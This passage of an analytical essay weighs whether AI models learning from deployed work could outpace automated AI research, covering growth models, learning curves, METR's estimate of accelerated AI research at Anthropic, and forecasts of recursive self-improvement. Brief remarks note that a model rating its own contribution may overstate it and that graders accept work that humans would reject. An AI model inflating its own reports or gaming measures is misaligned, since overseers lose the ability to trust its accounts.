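| 0.25 | −1 | 1.16× | 1.12× |

The results range from more than a tripling each year to a 12% rise, and most of that range comes from the exponents. The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of experience, because a larger model needs more chips per copy and better software gets more work out of each chip.

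### What factories suggest about the exponents

The best evidence on learning from work comes from factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), as Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Each doubling of the number built therefore cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. Wright's law generalises this to say that unit cost falls by a constant percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. American shipyards followed the same pattern during the Second World War, as their output rose from 26 ships in 1939 to 1,900 in 1943. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Growth and Learning-By-Doing* (2016) reports that the labour per ship fell by 16% to 22% with each doubling of cumulative production.

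Wright's law fits into the growth model. Let N be all the experience gathered so far and let ability be A = N^β. Since N grows by E each year,

dA/dt = β N^(β − 1) E = β A^(1 − 1/β) E.

This is the growth model with b = 1 and f = 1 − 1/β. For Wright's airframes, β is 1/3 and f is −2, so growth accelerates only if h is greater than 3. At that rate, a factory needs eight times as much total experience to double its productivity. A pooled model that learned at the same rate would speed up only if each doubling of its ability brought more than eight times as much work per year. Groth derives values of β between 0.17 and 0.35 from the wartime ships, so h would have to exceed about 5.9 at the lowest β and 2.9 at the highest.

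With a limited chip supply and β = 1/3, ability would grow at a third of g. If the chip supply grew 3.3-fold each year, ability would rise by 49% a year; if it grew 2.5-fold, by 36%. That would be extraordinary by industrial standards, though not an explosion. Groth cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

Wright's law may exaggerate how much experience contributes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products and technologies. The law's forecasts were about as good as those from assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. For most products, total output grew exponentially, so experience increased steadily over time, and either experience or the passage of time could explain the falling costs. Low prices can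 also increase production by attracting buyers.

Wartime production makes it possible to separate these explanations, because the armed forces bought according to battlefield needs and production later fell. Ford's output of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, yet labour per car kept falling. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) combined 152 monthly records of labour productivity with cost data on more than 500 military products. It attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, with large differences between products. If the same split held for Wright's airframes, β would be about 1/6 and the threshold for h would rise from 3 to 6.

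AI is hard to study for the same reason as most of the 51 products. Use, computing power and research spending have all risen together, so a better model in a year of heavier use is weak evidence that the use improved it. A developer could test whether use improves models by training two versions of a release, one on all the permitted records and one on a random half, with everything else the same.

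### Arrow's theory of growth

Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on learning curves in his 1962 paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. More machinery per worker could not account for the rise in incomes, so economists had assumed that technology improves with time. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and instead made productivity depend on experience in producing capital goods.

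In the version that Groth presents, K is the capital built up by past investment and productivity is T = K^λ. If L is the number of workers, their effective labour is TL. On a path of steady growth, capital must grow as fast as effective labour. With n as the growth rate of the workforce,

growth of K = λ × (growth of K) + n,

so capital and total output grow at n / (1 − λ), and output per worker grows at

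λn / (1 − λ).

With λ at 1/3 and a workforce that grows by 1% a year, output per worker rises by 0.5% a year. If the workforce stops growing, output per worker eventually stops growing too. Learning by doing increases the effect of growth from another source. Pooled learning does the same when chips limit the number of copies.

At λ = 1, output per worker could keep rising even with a constant workforce, and above 1 it would reach infinity in a finite time. Groth doubled the wartime estimates to allow for what firms learn from one another, and judged values above about 2/3 implausible. His reasoning, which he called tentative, puts ordinary industrial learning well below the level needed for an explosion.

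The deployment loop could still grow much faster than Arrow's economy without crossing the threshold at which growth accelerates. Its workforce consists of AI copies, and the supply of chips to run them has more than tripled each year, whereas human workforces grow by a percent or two.

### The unmeasured parameters

Researchers have estimates of g, but nobody has measured b, f or h for a model that learns from deployed copies in many jobs. The lack of an agreed scale of ability across jobs makes all three harder to estimate.

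Google's traffic figures show why h is hard to estimate. Use of its APIs rose more than fourfold in a year, but estimating h requires knowing how much the models improved and how much of the extra use came from that improvement rather than from lower prices or new products. Token counts also don't directly measure usable experience, because filters remove most records.

The limits on batch size give a rough guide to b. In the earlier example with five training steps a day, going from 50,000 copies to a million could at most double the progress. Twice the progress from twenty times the copies implies an average b of at most 0.23 over that range. With f at zero, h would then have to exceed 4.3. Smaller pools would have a higher b, so the model simplifies by treating b as constant.

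The sign of f is also uncertain. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, corrections helped the stronger model more, which would suggest a positive f, but comparing two models cannot determine the exponent.

### What could stop an acceleration

Even growth that starts above the threshold would end once the copies ran out of new tasks to learn from. In the accelerating example, ability reaches 100 times its starting level after about two years and nine months. If the economy has only enough new tasks for a hundredfold improvement, growth would stop there, and in practice it would slow earlier as unfamiliar tasks became scarce.

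New tasks can restart learning. Geanakoplos reports Arrow's conclusion that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Groth similarly notes that learning on one production line tends to peter out, while new products start new learning curves. Robert Solow's *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* (1997) presents a theory in which steady improvement alternates with innovations that arrive at random and suddenly reduce the labour needed. A pooled model would probably be good at steady improvement, but it is much less clear whether ordinary work would also lead it to enough innovations.

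Slow feedback limits growth in another way. Suppose that doubling a copy's skill at a job takes nine months of gathering and processing experience, which more copies could shorten, and three months of waiting for results. If the first part becomes ten times as fast, the doubling takes 3.9 months instead of twelve. It can never take less than three months, however many copies the developer adds.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described a partial remedy called a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that an earlier move was bad without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that abandons a poor line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn from that mistake immediately. Sutskever thought models could learn the same things without value functions, only more slowly. Value functions should help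 most on tasks where early signs of success or failure are reliable.

The time between releases matters because gains compound only when the developer releases them. Until then, the copies keep gathering experience at the old model's level. With one release a year, ability in the accelerating example reaches about 11 after three years instead of 256, and about 30 after four years instead of infinity. The percentage gains still increase from release to release, but runaway growth no longer occurs in the first four years. Shorter cycles bring the result closer to the original curve, but testing and slow feedback limit how short the cycles can be.

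### How the loop could still accelerate

Copies might get better at learning, for instance by finding out more quickly how a new firm works. Suppose the amount a model learns from each experience grows as A^m. With the airframe value of β, this raises f from −2 to m − 2, and growth accelerates if m + h exceeds 3. If doubling ability doubled both the work a model attracts and what it learns from each piece of work, m and h would each be 1, and growth would still slow.

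Better learning has a larger effect when chips are scarce, because it needs no extra copies. The steady growth rate becomes g / (3 − m). With m at 1 and the supply of chips growing 3.3-fold a year, ability would rise by 82% a year instead of 49%. If m reached 3, growth would accelerate despite the limit on chips. Harder work could have a similar effect if the model learned more from each record, as in Patel's August 2026 account of users bringing harder jobs to the best model.

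Earnings offer another route, because a developer can spend them on chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel put the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. At a cost of $12.5 million, the revenue from one megawatt could pay for four, before salaries and other expenses. If better models earn more and the developer spends the money on chips, the amount of experience again depends on the models' ability.

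One developer can grow this way for a while by outbidding others. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026. Taking all of it would triple their share, but they could do that only once. Epoch AI points out that when the leading developers hold most of the world's computing power, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion, so faster expansion would require dramatic changes in the economy.

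For earnings to cause an explosion, they would have to make g rise year after year, and so far g has not. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Patel was also cautious about such feedback. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected competition to stay fierce, partly because earlier supposed flywheels, such as user engagement, had done little to reduce it.

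The August interview describes leading developers moving computing power from serving customers to research and development. Chips bought with the earnings of deployed copies might therefore contribute more to the research loop than to the deployment loop.

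## Whether deployment could outpace automated AI research

A developer can use the chips it buys with its copies' earnings to deploy more copies or to run more experiments on how to build and train AI. The added copies bring in experience for the deployment loop, while the experiments feed the research loop. The table compares the two.

| | Deployment loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Hours for code edits, months or years where results come slowly, plus testing | Hours or days for a small experiment, weeks or months for a new large model |
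| Source of feedback | Users' corrections and the results of real work | Test scores and experiments |
| Main use of computing power | The copies' work, then training on their records | Research agents and experiments |
| Dependence on customers | Needs their work and their permission to learn from it | Needs their money, unless investors supply it |
| Skills gained | The jobs that customers hand over | AI research and coding directly, other skills through better general models |

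Automated AI research usually gets feedback sooner than deployment does, because a computer can score an experiment as soon as it ends. But a change that helps a small model can fail in a large one, and checking that with a full training run is slow.

Customers pay for the work of deployed copies, so the developer has to cover only the training. In the earlier example of a million copies, a year of daily training passes took about a fifth of the computation expected for one large training run. Research agents bring in no revenue until the model improves. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. If used every day at that rate, one researcher's agents would cost more than $2.5 million a year.

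Most of the disagreement is about the last row. Experiments in a data centre will make a model better at hospital rosters only if the better learning methods they produce also work on tasks the researchers never tested.

### How large a software explosion might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated how much AI progress the research loop could produce. They assumed that AI could already do all the work of AI researchers, and they counted only progress from better software. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Both chips and software contributed to that recent pace.

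The result depends on how much faster research becomes when AI takes over, how far software is from its limits, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the last of these, let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 2, that is about 0.71, so progress accelerates. With r at 0.5, every doubling takes twice as long as the last. The threshold is r = 1, which plays the same part here as the growth threshold does in the deployment loop.

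These estimates are considered guesses, and small changes in r make a large difference. They also apply to a loop that gets no new evidence from hospitals or building firms. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the idea as better AI making more and more efficient use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data.

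### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

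METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace rose by 90% and would have risen by only 18% without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

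The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations for the difference that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

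A new training method can also speed up progress without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models.

Even so, METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the research loop.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

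This is good evidence that research at one company has sped up. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because the index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers. Benchmark scores also cannot show how much a model learned from users' coding sessions, so part of the gain might come from learning during deployment.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work,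 but it did none of the work entirely without people.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model may overstate its own part in the work, but only a very large change in that bias could explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months.

The share does not translate directly into speed, because people may still do the parts that take longest. In Patel's discussion with three AI researchers in September 2026, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher works only twice as fast.

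Thomas Kwa of METR arrived at a higher figure for Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

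Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the early ones. In Schulman's experience, progress tends to stall where a model's judgement is weakest or where it can't check its own work, which suggests the last tasks will be harder.

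### What changed Patel's mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel also expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

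METR's assessment and the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the reason, but progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can matter more to them than many solved problems, whereas AI developers mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model. Searching through thousands of small ideas suits that goal very well.

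Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. An AI that persistently combined known ideas might have found it sooner. But the path to the transformer is easier to see in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have faced many other promising combinations, and testing them would have taken a lot of computing power.

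Patel answered his critics on 24 November. One of them, Cindy Wu, had argued that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can pursue without cheating. Patel thought good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed out that methods invented for a narrow purpose have often turned out to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

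Wu had also said that Patel skipped over the problem of getting data. Patel cited a study he had paid for, in which Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. The improvements came mainly from filtering text and producing synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This is a good answer for skills that people have already written about at length, but filtering can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as a roster's effect on a ward.

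The new position seems to conflict with Patel's argument in December 2025 that if developers were close to a human-like learner, their approach of training on checkable outcomes was "doomed". The two views are consistent if that approach only has to produce a good AI researcher, which then finds the better way of learning. Patel expects such researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

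He still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their weakness at learning makes them less productive. He once expected pooled work experience to start an intelligence explosion, but in his new account automated research starts it. Deployment matters later, when a much better learner uses it to pick up the details of particular jobs.

### Greenblatt on where the jump would come from

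Greenblatt's point about computation supports the same order of events. If a learner as efficient as a person could become vastly superhuman in a single training run, the decisive event would be the research that produced the learner, and most of the jump in capability would come before its deployed copies had done much work.

The conclusion depends on how much computation the learner needs. If it learned as much as a person from each experience but used a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the same run would cover about three human lifetimes instead of three thousand. Pooling the experience of many copies would then remain valuable for longer.

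The value of a lifetime of learning also depends on what is learned. A senior nurse has spent years seeing what happens on a ward after a bad roster. An AI could spend three thousand lifetimes reading, and know a great deal about hospitals, but still lack that experience. The best recent argument for deployment starts from this difference between reading and experience.

### Reed's case for deployment

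In May 2026, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that surpasses people in every field. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tom Reed expects an isolated data centre of AI researchers to improve its test scores much faster than its ability to do anything outside. His argument has four steps:

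1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things, and for most tasks it does not exist.
3. Simulations cannot supply it.
4. Models will therefore become superhuman in most fields only through work in the real economy.

Reed supports the first step by pointing out that AI ability is uneven. Models do well at the tasks developers train them on but can fail at simple, closely related ones. Mechanize, which sells practice environments to AI developers, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and is meant to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed doubts that developers would pay for this if skills spread easily from one task to another.

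The second step relies on the difference between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. These are nearly the same for programming, since the code is the work, but for most jobs people have left behind only advice and commentary. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that more efficient learning does not help when there is no relevant data to learn from, which is often the case.

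Reed gives two reasons for the third step. The first is that an AI that has never done a job cannot tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products at real prices. Even a clever AI cannot deduce this information in advance, because it doesn't exist until people act.

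The third step is strongest for work that depends on other people's choices, such as selling, negotiating or running a company. It is weaker for bookkeeping, where most of the rules are written down and a computer can generate a million sets of accounts with known errors.

Reed overstates the first step. The agents described earlier did better at new tasks after reading another model's notes, with no practice of their own, and the AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem could not have practised on solved versions of it. In the September discussion with Patel, Beren Millidge said that training on scored tasks already generalises to some extent. But when Patel asked why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036, Millidge suggested, much as Reed does, that AI might become extremely good at everything people test and still fail to carry that over to real work, though he thought this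 unlikely.

### Simulated practice and quick learning

AI developers are betting against Reed's view. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes them as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, in the hope that the models acquire general skills such as persisting despite mistakes. Optimists expect these skills to make up for weaknesses like inefficient learning. The essay itself is closer to Reed's view, since it criticizes AI companies for throwing away "the most valuable data".

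Simulated practice doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a learner has R real experiences of a trade and M simulated ones, and each simulated one is worth a fraction q of a real one. Let s be how much the learner gets out of each experience, compared with a current model. Its effective practice is

P = s (R + qM).

With s at 10 and a million simulated experiences, the formula gives these values:

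| Real experiences | Poor simulation (q = 0.001) | Good simulation (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.01 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.01 million | 11 million |

Going from a thousand real experiences to a million multiplies effective practice by about 500 if the simulation is poor, but by only 11 if it is good. Reed claims that for most trades both R and q are close to zero before deployment, so even a very large s has little effect. Nobody has measured q for hospital rosters or most other office work.

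Another reply accepts that AIs must practise on real work but expects this to take little time. New employees start with no experience of the firm and are useful within months. If researchers built an AI with far better sample efficiency, it could be released without knowing how to do most jobs and still master them soon afterwards.

Reed doubts that researchers could build it in isolation. To find out which of two learning methods is better, they would need to try them on a wide range of real problems, like the range evolution had when it shaped the human brain. Patel's unfamiliar video games are a partial answer, because each game is new to the model and the score is clear. Developers could test whether a method that works better on new games also works better in new workplaces by trying it in a few hundred volunteer firms. That would be deployment, but on a far smaller scale than a whole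 economy.

AI developers could also recreate parts of the economy for themselves. Reed mentions factories whose workers wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be very expensive, but it would get around customers' refusal to share records. The factories would still run only as fast as physical processes allow.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related argument about the economy in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research and development accounts for a fairly small part of past growth in output per worker, and that much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. AI that could do ordinary jobs would therefore add more to the economy than AI that could only do research.

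They also expected broad automation to come first. Besides reasoning, most scientific research requires people to handle equipment, run experiments and coordinate with one another. AI that could do all of that could probably do most other jobs too. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while laboratories and computing power stay the same, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting for access to them.

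The events of 2026 have weakened the argument about timing, at least for AI research. That work happens on computers, and the share of it led by Claude at Anthropic rose from almost none to a quarter in six months, while Patel still had no AI video editor. The argument about waiting for experiments is still serious, because METR's published findings cover a period in which Anthropic's computing power was also growing. The argument about value is unaffected, because even if a research loop produced the most capable model in the world, most of the economic benefit would still come from deploying copies.

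### Forecasts in late 2026

Erdil debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that a research loop would run away within three years, because he thought the evidence did not support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, after which weaknesses such as inefficient learning would "melt away" fairly quickly.

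Their dates for the wider economy are much further apart. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots would fold laundry at about human speed. The video game prediction is close to one of Patel's tests of general learning, so if it comes true, Patel will have stronger evidence by the end of 2027.

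Erdil was once more cautious. About two years after ChatGPT's release, Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu and asked why automating all remote work should take another 30 years. The two forecasts may not cover quite the same jobs, but both Erdil and Patel have moved towards earlier dates.

Nathan Lambert expects a fast research loop but no explosion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, there might still be no human-like learner even after AI has automated most of the engineering.

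Ilya Sutskever also thinks that ideas have become the scarce resource. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. He gave Patel several reasons for not predicting the speed of deployment, such as differences in national rules. Those reasons apply much less to a research loop inside one company, which is one reason people who forecast automated AI research are willing to give specific years.

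### How the loops combine

In the formula for effective practice, research mainly raises s, the amount a model learns from each experience, though it can also raise q by producing better simulations. Deployment raises R. Since the formula multiplies s by the amount of practice, progress in one loop makes progress in the other more valuable. For example, a model with ten times the sample efficiency learns ten times as much from each hospital record.

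Deployment also helps researchers choose what to work on. If copies in many trades keep failing in the same way, say by forgetting why they made an earlier change, researchers can use the records of those failures to decide which weakness to fix and to test the solution realistically. Without such records, they might spend months on improvements that raise a benchmark score but that no customer would notice.

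AI researchers could plausibly find a more efficient learning method, using games, code and mathematics as tests. The developer would then try it with a limited group of customers and use the records to find where it fails. After researchers corrected the method, the next release would learn new jobs faster, so more firms would use it for more kinds of work.

In this sequence, speeding up the slower part saves more time. If finding the method takes five years and learning the jobs takes six months, doubling the speed of research saves two and a half years, while doubling the speed of deployment saves three months. The speedup at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of when the whole process will finish, unless research is the slower part.

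The loops also compete for chips. A developer that sees quick returns from research may give it chips that would otherwise serve customers. Deployed copies would then gain less experience, just when a better learner could make the most of it. A developer short of data for a particular trade would instead have reason to favor deployment, and might offer customers the discounts that Patel predicted.

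### What a delayed release gives up

What a developer loses by holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos for about four months, depends on the kind of work.

For programming and AI research, a developer loses little learning by withholding a model from release, because it can use the model itself. Its engineers give the new model hard tasks and correct it, and the developer needs no one else's permission to learn from the results. Reed makes the same exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work. Progress on these tasks did not stop while models were unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that counting Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

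The developer has no such substitute when the task is hospital rosters. The older public model still produces records, and people's corrections of its mistakes are useful for training the new one. But those records don't include the new model's mistakes or the jobs that customers would not trust to the older model. If feedback takes a year, delaying the new model's release by four months delays the first results by four months, whatever happens in the laboratory.

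Suppose a developer delays releasing a model so that it can use the model for research, and this doubles the pace of progress. In four months, the developer makes what would have been eight months of progress in the areas that research improves. A rival that releases a weaker model immediately gains four months of experience in hospitals and building firms. The rival comes out ahead only in trades where it can learn more from that experience than the developer gains from the extra research, and only if it has permission to learn from the experience.

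### Facts and definitions

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Reed and Patel disagree about how much of what a model learns from tests and games carries over to a job it has never done. A developer could measure this by training a model with a promising new learning method, placing it in a trade left out of its training, and recording how many weeks it takes to reach the level of an experienced worker. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how long AI researchers can keep speeding up their own work before they run short of computing power or real data. Results from companies such as Anthropic over the next few years will provide evidence on this, if people outside those companies can see them.

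Other disagreements come from how people define their terms. Patel and Sutskever agreed to call a mind superintelligent if it can learn every job, and a research loop could produce such a mind inside a data centre. Superintelligence more commonly means a mind that already surpasses people in every field, and by that definition the same AI would still have to learn outside the data centre. "Deployment" also has several meanings. It can include engineers using an unreleased model at work or a developer building a factory to collect data, but neither resembles a million copies spread across the economy.

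One loop could "outpace" the other by being the first to produce a model better than any human expert, by contributing more of the model's ability, or by adding more to the economy. Erdil and Barnett's essay is mainly about the economy, and Kokotajlo's forecast is about which loop gets there first, so both could be right.

Suppose automated researchers produce a superb learner in 2028, and its copies then master most occupations during nine months of work for customers. Patel could call these events an explosion in AI research, and Reed could say of the same events that superintelligence had needed deployment. They would still have disagreed beforehand about how long the copies would take to learn, since Reed expects real-world learning to be slow and expensive, while Patel expects the whole process to be over by 2030.
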